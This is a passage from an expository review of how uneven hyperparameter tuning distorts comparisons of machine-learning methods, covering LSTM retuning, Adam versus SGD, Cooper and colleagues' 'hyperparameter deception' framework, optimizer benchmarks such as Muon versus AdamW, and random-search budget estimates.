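The problem is older than LoRA. In the mid-2010s, the standard language model was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Researchers kept proposing replacements that scored better. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM and two of these newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had found.

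They used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate, weight decay, several dropout rates and the division of weights between parts of the network. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM and chose configurations by validation score. The table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

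| Network | Earlier published result | Retuned, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The published results put the LSTM last, and the retuned ones put it first. All three improved, but the LSTM gained 10.7 points and the others only 3.2 and 4.3. Melis and colleagues think it likely that the developers of the highway network had already tuned it more extensively, which is hard to avoid while developing a model. The NAS results had come from a grid search, so there was less left to gain. (Some of the LSTM's improvement comes from changes to its structure and dropout, not only from better values.)

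The new ranking is better supported for the highway network than for NAS. Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 statistically robust on this data, but they tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers, and NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, indistinguishable from NAS's 59.7. On Wikitext-2, a second dataset, the one-layer LSTM had a clearer lead, at 65.9 against 69.8. On a third, where the models predict single characters, LSTMs and highway networks were nearly equal, though all trained for only about a tenth as long as the published highway network.

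Copying settings from another dataset can also worsen results. Earlier papers had evaluated models on Wikitext-2 using configurations tuned on the Penn Treebank, unchanged. When Melis and colleagues did this with the one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning on Wikitext-2 itself lowered it to 65.9, an improvement more than twice as large as the LSTM's lead over NAS.

Later work on LSTMs also used this method. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) proposed a new variant and tuned it and the plain LSTM with the same kind of automatic tuner, adding the variant's two extra hyperparameters to its search. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) followed the same experimental setup and got better scores from the Mogrifier LSTM, but it also changed the architecture, so the improvement cannot be credited to tuning alone.

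### Image classification with little data

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary classifier with eight methods for learning to classify images from a few dozen examples per class. The methods were published between 2017 and 2021, and the six datasets ranged from bird photographs to medieval handwriting. Each method got 100 or 250 hyperparameter trials per dataset. The researchers chose the best configurations on validation data, then trained each one ten times and scored it on separate test data.

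The ordinary classifier averaged 67.90% across the datasets. Only one specialised method, Harmonic Networks, did better, with 68.70%, and the next best reached 64.92%. On a small sample of CIFAR-10, typical default values for the learning rate and weight decay gave the ordinary classifier about 46%, and the best values gave about 58%. Even papers that tuned the learning rate often kept weight decay between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Small datasets need stronger regularization, so the best weight decays that Brigato and colleagues found were higher, between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻².

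They also checked whether poorly tuned baselines explained the published gains. In three comparisons with earlier work that used similar data and the same network, the retuned classifier beat the published baselines by about 6, 12 and 18 points. The specialised methods from the same papers scored within about two points of their published results in two cases and five points higher in the third. The original researchers had apparently tuned their own methods fairly well and left the baselines at their defaults. These comparisons are inexact because each paper drew its own sample of images.

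The benchmark itself may slightly favor the ordinary classifier. After preliminary experiments with that classifier, Brigato and colleagues set the length of training, the number of trials and the rule for stopping weak trials early. Methods with hyperparameters of their own also had a larger search space but the same number of trials. These choices could explain some of the small gaps, but probably not the 18 points by which the retuned classifier beat one published baseline.

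Lee and colleagues list similar re-evaluations in recommender systems, metric learning and several other areas, some of which predate theirs. Researchers have been slow to change their practice. Of the seven papers published in 2026 in Lee and colleagues' LoRA audit, two had tuned the baseline's learning rate.

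## Optimizer comparisons and the choice of search range

Tuning one or two hyperparameters per method was enough to remove most of the reported differences between LoRA variants. Optimizers have more hyperparameters to tune. Adam has a learning rate, two averaging settings and the small constant ε, so anyone comparing it with another optimizer has to decide which of these to search and over what range. Since 2017, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same optimizers because they made this decision differently.

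### Adam against gradient descent

By 2017, Adam was the default optimizer in many deep learning frameworks. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared three adaptive methods, Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, with two simpler ones, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SGD with momentum. Adaptive methods use a separate step size for each parameter. SGD is plain gradient descent on batches, and momentum carries part of each step over into the next.

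The four tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two kinds of sentence parsing. SGD and momentum did better on held-out data in all four, even where the adaptive methods had an equal or lower training loss.

The tuning was careful by the standards of the field. For each optimizer, Wilson and colleagues tried five learning rates on a logarithmic grid, added more whenever the best one lay at the edge, and compared two ways of lowering the rate during training. They ran each experiment five times. They left every other hyperparameter at its default, because a grid over all of them would have taken too much computation and the learning rate and its schedule had mattered most.

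They also constructed a problem on which adaptive methods fail. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label, the next two features are always 1, and a few more features are unique to that example. Only the first feature helps classify new examples. Starting from zero, all three adaptive methods end with weights of either $+\tau$ or $-\tau$. If most training examples are positive, the first three weights are all $+\tau$, so a new example scores $\tau(y + 2)$, which is $3\tau$ for a positive example and $\tau$ for a negative one. Both scores are above zero, so the model labels everything positive, and with nearly balanced classes it is wrong almost half the time. SGD finds the smallest weights that fit the training data and makes no errors on new examples.

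The construction proves that an adaptive method can generalize badly, but not that it usually does. It also leaves out ε, which turned out to matter.

### Why a fully tuned Adam cannot lose to momentum

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out that Adam can imitate momentum. Adam moves a weight by

$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

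where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $m$ and $v$ are the running averages from the AdamW formula. The default ε is 10⁻⁸, so $\sqrt{v}$ makes up nearly all of the denominator. If ε is instead much larger than any gradient, the denominator is practically ε for every weight. The step becomes $(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m$, which is a momentum step with a learning rate proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$.

If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, Adam with the default ε and a learning rate of 0.001 moves both by 0.001 per step. With ε at 100 and a learning rate of 10, it moves them by 0.099 and 0.001, almost the 100-to-1 ratio of their gradients. The learning rate must increase with ε, or training practically stops.

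Choi and colleagues say that one optimizer includes another if its settings can reproduce the other arbitrarily closely. Adam and RMSProp both include momentum, and momentum includes SGD, which is momentum with the momentum set to zero. An optimizer's best possible score is therefore at least as good as that of any optimizer it includes. Suppose Adam scores two points below momentum in an experiment. Adam's shortfall, the gap between its best possible score and the score the search found, must then exceed momentum's by at least two points. The experiment has exposed a fault in the search, even if the paper presents the result as a finding about Adam.

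The same reasoning applies to any new method that a setting can switch off, such as an added penalty whose strength can be zero. After full tuning, such a method can do no worse than tie, so a tie is poor evidence for it.

To test whether this matters in practice, Choi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wilson and colleagues with several search spaces.

| What the search covered | ε in Adam | Test error |
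|---|---|---|
| The original grid of learning rates | Original value | Adam and RMSProp worse, as in 2017 |
| Learning rate, plus momentum or ε | Searched | All four optimizers nearly identical |
| Learning rate and its decay schedule | Original value | Equal within error bars |
| All of these, plus the averaging settings and an L2 penalty | Searched | Better for all four, still no difference |

The second row is a rather hollow victory for Adam. The search settled on values of ε between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰, at which Adam is momentum in all but name. This confirms the inclusion argument but doesn't help anyone who runs Adam at its usual ε. The third row does help them, because ε stayed where it was and a better decay schedule closed the gap. (That row also used different training code, which may have contributed.)

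The DeepOBS benchmark had ranked Adam below momentum on another image task after tuning only the learning rate. Choi and colleagues reproduced that ranking too, then reversed it by tuning all the hyperparameters. Some differences between optimizers remained after tuning. Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error on a language model, while the choice of optimizer hardly mattered on one CIFAR-10 network.

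### Where a finite budget breaks the argument

The inclusion argument is about the best scores each optimizer can attain, and a real search may not come close to them. Choi and colleagues ran 10 to 100 trials per optimizer and never saw a more general optimizer do worse than its special case by more than the error bars. They say fewer than 20 trials would have given similar results in many cases.

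However, earlier experiments had already narrowed the ranges used in those trials, and some of the first attempts at narrowing went badly enough that the researchers had to repeat them. For Adam in the second row of the table, the initial range covered 20 orders of magnitude for ε and six for the ratio $\alpha/\epsilon$, while the final range covered four and two. A random trial from the initial range lands in the final one with probability 4/20 × 2/6, or 1 in 15, so 16 such trials would all miss it about a third of the time. Good settings may exist outside the final range, but much of Adam's tuning clearly happened before the counted trials began.

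Past experience is little help in choosing a search range. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across just four tasks. Someone who can run only a few trials may therefore get a better result from momentum, which has two hyperparameters, than from a version of Adam with four.

The argument also does not apply to optimizers that do not include each other, such as Adam, RMSProp and NAdam (Adam with Nesterov momentum), none of which won consistently. For these comparisons, and for most comparisons with newer optimizers, the ranking has to come from experiments and therefore depends on the search space the experimenters choose.

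### Hyperparameter deception

Cooper and colleagues took this dispute as their main example. They repeated both sides of it on CIFAR-10. They first found Adam worse, then found it about as good when they included ε in the search. They call the problem hyperparameter deception. A procedure for comparing two methods is deceptive if it can lead to the conclusion "A is better" with some search settings and "A is not better" with others, even if nobody is dishonest.

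A small change in the search grid can change which optimizer appears better. Cooper and colleagues trained an LSTM on Wikitext-2 with Nesterov momentum and with ordinary momentum, ten times per optimizer and grid. Nesterov did better when the grid of learning rates was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but ordinary momentum did better when it was 10, 20, 30 and 40. Every rate in the second grid is also in the first, so unless the reversal was noise, the second grid left out the rate that worked best for Nesterov.

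To make the idea exact, they imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead a reader about two methods. The demon represents the worst that careless or lucky choices could do. It may run any search with any range and any seed, erase any of the records, and present the rest. It cannot tamper with the random number generator, and its expected running time is limited to $t$.

Two logical operators then describe the situation. The possibility operator, $\Diamond_t\,p$, means that the demon has some strategy that is certain to make $p$ true within an expected time of $t$. The belief operator, $B\,p$, means that the reader concludes $p$ from the records presented. The reader must be consistent, so the same records never support both $p$ and its negation $\neg p$, but the reader may also conclude nothing. A procedure is safe against deception if

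$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t\,B\,p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t\,B\,\neg p)$$

The demon must not be able to produce belief in $p$ with some choices and belief in its opposite with others. The CIFAR-10 case fails this test when $p$ is "SGD and momentum beat Adam", because one search supports $p$ and another supports the reverse.

A sceptical reader can always meet the condition by adopting a stricter rule: conclude $p$ only if the records support it and the demon could not have produced records supporting $\neg p$ within time $t$. If the demon can make this reader believe $p$, then it cannot produce records supporting $\neg p$ in that time. It therefore cannot also make the reader believe $\neg p$, because that would require such records. However, nobody can check the second half of the rule without knowing everything the demon might do.

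### Why more seeds do not help

A significance test compares the difference between two methods with the variation between runs, but it cannot show whether a wider hyperparameter search would reverse that difference. In the invented table near the start, A leads B by four points at a learning rate of 0.001, although A's best score is a point below B's. More seeds would narrow the interval around A's lead, which is real at that setting, but would not reveal that B wins when the search is wider.

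Cooper and colleagues found that Adam's deficit on CIFAR-10 was statistically significant but disappeared when they searched over ε. They reject the idea of treating the search range as another source of random variation and widening the error bars to match, because researchers do not draw their ranges from any distribution, and nobody knows which distribution would be right. Modal logic, the logic of possibility, does not need such a distribution because it describes only what could happen, not how probable it is.

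### What the defence costs

To apply the sceptical reader's approach in practice, a researcher runs $K \times R$ random search trials, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, and draws a separate conclusion from each group. The researcher accepts a conclusion only if all $R$ groups agree. A demon would need every group in the same set of trials to favour its preferred conclusion, which becomes less likely with each group added.

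Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe against a demon with budget $t$ if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits the demon's choice of search distribution by requiring that no set of configurations be more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. For fixed $K$ and $\gamma$, quadrupling the demon's budget only doubles the computation the honest researcher needs. The method guarantees only consistency, not that it will identify the better optimizer.

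The factor $e^{\gamma K}$ is the trouble. With groups of ten trials and a demon who can run 10,000, the formula gives these costs:

| Largest permitted ratio, $e^\gamma$ | Groups | Trials for the honest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no freedom at all) | 32 | 320 |
| 1.1 | 51 | 510 |
| 1.5 | 241 | 2,410 |
| 2 | 1,012 | 10,120 |

At a ratio of two, the honest researcher needs more trials than the demon has. (The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer might do, but the cost still rises steeply with the size of the groups.)

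A more serious limitation is that the condition excludes differences in search range, which caused the dispute. If two people sample uniformly from different ranges, at least one range contains configurations that are impossible under the other, so the ratio of their sampling probabilities is infinite there and no finite $\gamma$ can bound it. An extreme case is when one person fixes ε at 10⁻⁸ and another searches it between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰. The theorem therefore applies only when people agree on the range and differ in how densely they sample parts of it.

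The experimental test was looser than the theorem. Cooper and colleagues first searched for a good range of ε and chose 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They then ran 200 trials for each of three optimizers, repeatedly drew samples of 11 results, and took a majority verdict from each sample. About 79% of the verdicts went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 83% went against the claim that momentum beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement rejects both claims. At 80% the researcher rejects only the claim about momentum, and at 90% concludes nothing about either. The result therefore depends on the threshold, which the researcher also has to choose. Some momentum runs also ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, so the votes partly measured how often a random setting fails.

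This procedure takes too much compute to run before publishing, and it depends too much on its own settings. The paper's simpler advice is more useful. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the search range and extend it until performance starts to get worse. Narrower claims also help. Cooper and colleagues say the contradiction might never have arisen if the 2017 paper had claimed only that Adam generalizes worse at small values of ε. The decay schedule experiment suggests that even this claim would have needed the qualifier "under these schedules".

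### Eleven optimizers for language models

AdamW has since replaced Adam as the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers have proposed alternatives, often reporting that they are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues tested these claims in a paper first published in September 2025 and revised in October 2026. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter.

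Speedup here measures savings in training data. If an optimizer reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. To estimate how many tokens AdamW would need, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to its results at each model size.

They tested the AdamW baseline that several of the earlier papers had used, a training recipe from GPT-3 with a peak learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as this baseline may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

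For their own comparison, they tuned by coordinate descent. They varied one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing improved. For AdamW, the search covered eight hyperparameters, including warmup, batch size and ε. In one example, doubling the warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale.

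Against this baseline, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best were matrix-based methods such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. Their speedup was about 1.3 to 1.4 times on the smaller models and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, it no longer improved results on downstream tasks, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. The paper that introduced SOAP used a separately tuned baseline, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

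A 1.1-fold saving in tokens may not save any time, because matrix-based optimizers do extra work at every step. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good implementations keep this overhead below 10%, but overhead near that limit would cancel nearly all of the gain.

The ranking was also fragile. Doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value removed most of its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces the noise in its updates. Muon led with up to four times the recommended data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. During learning rate decay, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once.

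The search also has weaknesses. Coordinate descent stops when no single change helps, even if changing two hyperparameters together would. The learning rate and weight decay are a likely example, because they act partly through their product. At 1.2 billion parameters, the researchers predicted the settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full sweep only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss found. If the predictions for Muon and SOAP were worse, poor tuning accounts for part of the drop in speedup to 1.1. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the speedup had already begun to fall among the smaller models, where every optimizer was tuned.

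### A benchmark that disagrees

Semenov and colleagues studied the same question in another 2025 benchmark and got a different ranking. According to Wen and colleagues, both groups found that Mars is faster than AdamW and that good results need some weight decay and a learning rate that falls to a low value. But Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars.

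Wen and colleagues attribute most of this to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other benchmark used 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per batch on models of about 130 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches are small. Hardware probably determined both groups' batch sizes. Wen's group had 128 specialised chips, which it could use fully only with large batches, and the other group appears to have used between one and eight graphics cards.

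For the larger experiments by Semenov and colleagues, which used models of 720 million parameters and batches of a million tokens, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and not tuned for some optimizers, while Wen and colleagues' sweeps at 520 million parameters favoured 0.004 to 0.008. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the parts of the network that Muon does not train.

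This account comes from one side, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation initial. They did not run the obvious test, which was to rerun the other benchmark with their own settings. The batch size explanation is still plausible, because Dang and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed with batch size even after retuning at each size. If it is right, both benchmarks can be correct for the batch sizes they used, and neither supports an unqualified claim that Muon is better or worse than Mars.

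The explanation for the larger models is weaker. A low learning rate hurts only optimizers whose best rate is higher, so it could have produced the reversal only if it hurt Muon more than Mars, and the explanation does not show that it did.

### A small gain that survives tuning

Xin measured how much of Muon-SW's reported gain over Muon comes from tuning. Muon keeps the weight decay coefficient constant, while Muon-SW lowers it as the learning rate falls. With both optimizers at the same setting on a model with 1.9 million active parameters, Muon-SW was better by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text. This gain is equivalent to using a third less compute (a speedup of 1.52).

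Xin then tuned the learning rate and its product with the weight decay for each version separately. The lead shrank to 0.0026, a speedup of 1.03. About 93% of the original advantage arose because ordinary Muon had fallen further short of its own tuned result than the other version had. The shared decay was too strong for both versions, but much more so for ordinary Muon.

The remaining difference was probably real. Muon-SW won with all four seeds, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The interval extends slightly below 0.002, which Xin had set before the experiment as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

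The surviving share rose with model size. The figures below come from a simpler search that varied only the product, so the first tuned gap is 0.0036 rather than 0.0026.

| Active parameters | Untuned gap | Tuned gap | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The last column overstates the trend. The share doubled, but the tuned gap grew by only 43%. The rest of the rise came from the untuned gap, which shrank because the shared setting was less bad for ordinary Muon on larger models.

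Even the 43% figure is weakly supported. The increase of 0.0015, measured with one seed at each of the two larger sizes, is only about twice the seed-to-seed variation in the gap at the smallest size. Three of the four fitted optima at the larger sizes lay outside the sweep, so a wider sweep could change the tuned gaps. The largest model is also far smaller than any production language model. Wen and colleagues saw Muon's lead over AdamW shrink with model size, but that is a different comparison and gives little evidence about whether the benefit of Muon-SW would grow.

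Reusing a small model's settings would have caused errors of similar size. At the largest size, the product that Xin extrapolated from the smaller models was too high, which made the result worse by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for Muon-SW. Gains this small cannot be measured with settings chosen for a model of another size.

### Matrix factorization, where the sweep can be thorough

Tuning shrank these gains but did not remove all of them, and it is hard to tell from language models why some remain. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) uses a problem small enough for a more thorough hyperparameter search. The task is to write a matrix, usually 100 by 100, as the product of two thinner ones. One might expect the structure of Muon's updates to help here, and earlier work had reported that it did.

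The study tested each optimizer at 20 to 25 learning rates, with three seeds per rate, on 19 versions of the problem. For ordinary factorization and for completing a matrix with missing entries, the final loss typically varied by 11 orders of magnitude across the learning rates. The best rates for different optimizers typically differed by a factor of 30 to 1,000, depending on the kind of problem, so any shared rate was bad for at least one of them. In nearly all 19 versions, the optimizers ranked differently at a default rate of about 0.001 than they did after tuning.

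The table shows the final loss at each optimizer's best learning rate for some of the versions. The condition number is the ratio of the target matrix's largest scale to its smallest, and higher values make the problem harder.

| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization, condition number 25 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Factorization, condition number 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
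| Missing entries, condition number 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Missing entries, condition number 625 | 0.0098 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| No negative numbers allowed, rank 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0061 | 0.48 |
| No negative numbers allowed, rank 50 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 |

Muon lost its reported advantage on ordinary factorization, where it did worse than AdamW, and the two were close when entries were missing. When the factors had to be non-negative, Muon won in five of six versions, usually by a wide margin, and roughly tied in the sixth. Parviz and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates discourage redundant columns in the two factors. AdamW did just as well on a smoother non-negative matrix, however, so Muon's advantage doesn't extend to every problem of this kind.

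Some of the large ratios matter less than they appear to. Losses of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹¹ both mean that the optimizer has essentially recovered the matrix. The gap between 10⁻⁹ and 0.006 does matter, because a loss of 0.006 is a visible error. Muon's results on ordinary factorization could also depend on the shared rule for lowering the learning rate. Muon takes steps of nearly the same size however small the gradient is, so it can settle precisely only if the learning rate becomes very small.

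Parviz and colleagues searched only the learning rate and left momentum and the other settings at standard values. Wilson and colleagues had searched only slightly more in 2017, so a wider search could still change some of these rankings.

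## Deciding how much to search and how to divide the effort

Parviz and colleagues could try 20 or more learning rates per optimizer because factorizing a 100-by-100 matrix takes little time. Researchers who compare methods on a large network can do far fewer runs, so they have to decide how many configurations to try for each method and how much compute to reserve for repeating the best ones.

### Grid, random and model-guided search

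With three hyperparameters, including the learning rate, and four values of each, a grid search takes 64 trials but tests only four learning rates. A random search draws a new value for each hyperparameter in every trial, so 64 trials test 64 learning rates. This helps when one or two hyperparameters matter much more than the rest, because a grid then uses most of its trials to change settings that make little difference. According to *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), random sampling is the better choice for most search spaces. Quasirandom search is a variant that spreads the points more evenly.

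Model-guided search, such as Bayesian optimization, may find good settings sooner, but it needs some results to learn from, and its trials are harder to run in parallel. In *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) gave a Bayesian optimization tool five sequential trials to set seven hyperparameters on each of eight training tasks. It reached the target error on two tasks, and on three when given ten trials.

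Because random trials are independent draws from a known distribution, a researcher can also calculate what a given number of them is likely to achieve.

### The chance of finding a good configuration

Suppose a configuration counts as good if it belongs to the best fraction $q$ of the search space. One random trial misses that region with probability $1-q$, and $T$ independent trials all miss it with probability $(1-q)^T$. The chance that at least one trial is good is therefore

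$$P = 1-(1-q)^T$$

| Random trials | Best 10% of the space | Best 5% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

The often-quoted figure of about 60 trials comes from the last row. It holds for any number of hyperparameters, but it depends on the ranges the experimenter chose, because the formula refers to a share of the search space. If good settings fill 5% of the space and the experimenter doubles the ranges of two hyperparameters without adding any good settings, that share drops to 1.25%. The chance that 59 trials find a good setting then falls from 95% to 52%.

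A configuration in the best 5% may not be good enough either. Medapati and colleagues drew 200 configurations from a broad space, and only two of them reached the target on one image classification task. If the true share is 1%, 59 trials would find such a configuration less than half the time.

The chance that a value chosen without a search lands in the best 5% depends on where the value came from, so it can differ from the 5% chance of a single random draw ($T=1$). Someone who sets the learning rate to 0.001 may know that the value works on similar tasks, in which case the chance is much higher than 5%, or may have copied it from a quite different task, in which case it could be lower. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared a software library's default values with random ones for six algorithms. Depending on the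 algorithm, 33% to 63% of the defaults lay in the region where good configurations usually fall, compared with 52% to 63% of values drawn at random from the search space. For at least one algorithm, therefore, the defaults fell in that region less often than random values did.

When two methods share an arbitrary configuration, somebody usually chose it because it had worked for one of them. The resulting error favours that method and will not average out over many papers that copy the same configuration.

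### The expected best score at each budget

The formula above gives the chance of finding a good configuration but not the score. Dodge and colleagues showed how to estimate the score from trials that a researcher has already run. Let $F(v)$ be the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ the share that scored less than $v$. The best of $n$ random trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $F(v)^n$. The expected best score is then

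$$E_n = \sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big]$$

In an invented example, a random configuration is equally likely to score 60, 70 or 90 with method A, and equally likely to score 78, 79 or 80 with method B. With one trial, A averages 73.3 and B averages 79.0. Two trials of A have nine equally likely outcomes. The better of the two scores is 90 in five of them, 70 in three and 60 in one, so the better score averages 80.0.

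| Trials per method | A, expected best | B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| 3 | 83.7 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 89.7 | 80.0 |

On average, B is the better choice for one trial and A for two or more. With two trials, though, A still fails to reach 90 in four cases out of nine, and in those cases B scores at least eight points higher. Someone who will run this search only once might reasonably prefer B.

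Dodge and colleagues found cases where the best model changed with the search budget. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network to rate the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the network did better after that. They also compared three ways of feeding words into a text classifier, with the budget measured in hours. Simple word vectors were best below two hours, features from a pretrained language model called ELMo were best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning ELMo was best at ten days. An earlier paper had recommended using ELMo features over fine-tuning ELMo, which was right for budgets in the middle of that range.

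The estimate is flawed when trials are few, because it treats the observed trials as the whole population and may draw the same one twice. If 60, 70 and 90 were just three trials from a large search space, the formula would still give 80.0 for a budget of two. The average best of two different trials is 83.3, and that version is unbiased. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased replacement. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better, so a slightly biased estimate can be safer to use if it varies less.

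With any estimator, the right-hand end of the curve depends on very few trials. With 50 trials, the best one carries 18% of the weight in the original estimate for a budget of ten, and 64% for a budget of 50. A confidence band around the curve, like the 70% bands Medapati and colleagues drew, makes this visible. The curve also gives no estimate for budgets larger than the number of trials run.

### When scores level off and when rankings settle

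Omi and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on how many trials are enough. They used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies (rules for controlling a robot or playing a video game) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. They ran 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, then examined how closely smaller searches would have matched the full one.

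In continuous control, where the policy sets quantities such as the force on a joint, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search can find a good configuration for every method and still rank them wrongly, because the differences between methods may be smaller than the gains that more trials would bring. In discrete control, where the policy chooses among a few buttons in Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept rising.

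Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. That seems right for finding a good policy, but less so for ranking methods that perform similarly. Smaller searches are compared with the 200-trial ranking, which is not itself the ground truth. Agreement is necessarily perfect at 200 trials, so we cannot tell from the curves whether 200 trials were enough.

In the same data, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the 731 pairs examined, or in 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. This partly reflects the width of the search space, since a space full of bad settings will always produce a large spread. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It therefore makes sense to try new configurations first. Once several leading ones score about the same, retraining them with fresh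 seeds is a better use of further compute, because the top-scoring trial was probably a little lucky.

Using more datasets leaves less compute for each one. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of ten from their 57 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25% of the time. With sets of 20, this fell to 15%. Someone with 600 runs for two methods could give each method 25 trials and 5 repeats on each of ten datasets, or 145 trials and 5 repeats on each of two. The first plan is usually better for supporting a general claim.

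### A better optimizer that needs more trials

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice between Muon and AdamW depends on the tuning budget. They tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on four small tasks, two with language models and two with image classifiers. They then simulated a user who tries only a few of the 23, picked at random. The user's regret is the percentage by which their result falls short of the best of the 23, measured by validation loss averaged over training.

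| Configurations tried | AdamW, expected regret | Muon, expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

At the selected configurations, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. Its lead in averaged validation loss was large on the image tasks (17% and 22%) but only 3.25% and 4.46% on the language models. A rough calculation suggests what this means for a user with one trial. If AdamW's best loss on the smaller language model is 100, Muon's is 96.75. Adding the regrets for one random configuration gives about 107.5 for AdamW and 110.0 for Muon. With five configurations the figures are 100.4 and 98.4. AdamW would then be the better bet for one trial and Muon for five, while on the image tasks Muon would lead even at one. (The regrets pool all four tasks and come from shorter runs than the leads, so the crossing point is only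 approximate.)

The 23 configurations were not a random sample, so the regrets are limited evidence about Muon in general. The researchers started with 12, added six beyond the edges of the first grid, then added five with low or high learning rates or strong weight decay. These extreme additions make a random pick worse, possibly more so for one optimizer than for the other. The researchers also ran each configuration with a single seed and for only a fifth of the full length.

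### What counts as an equal search

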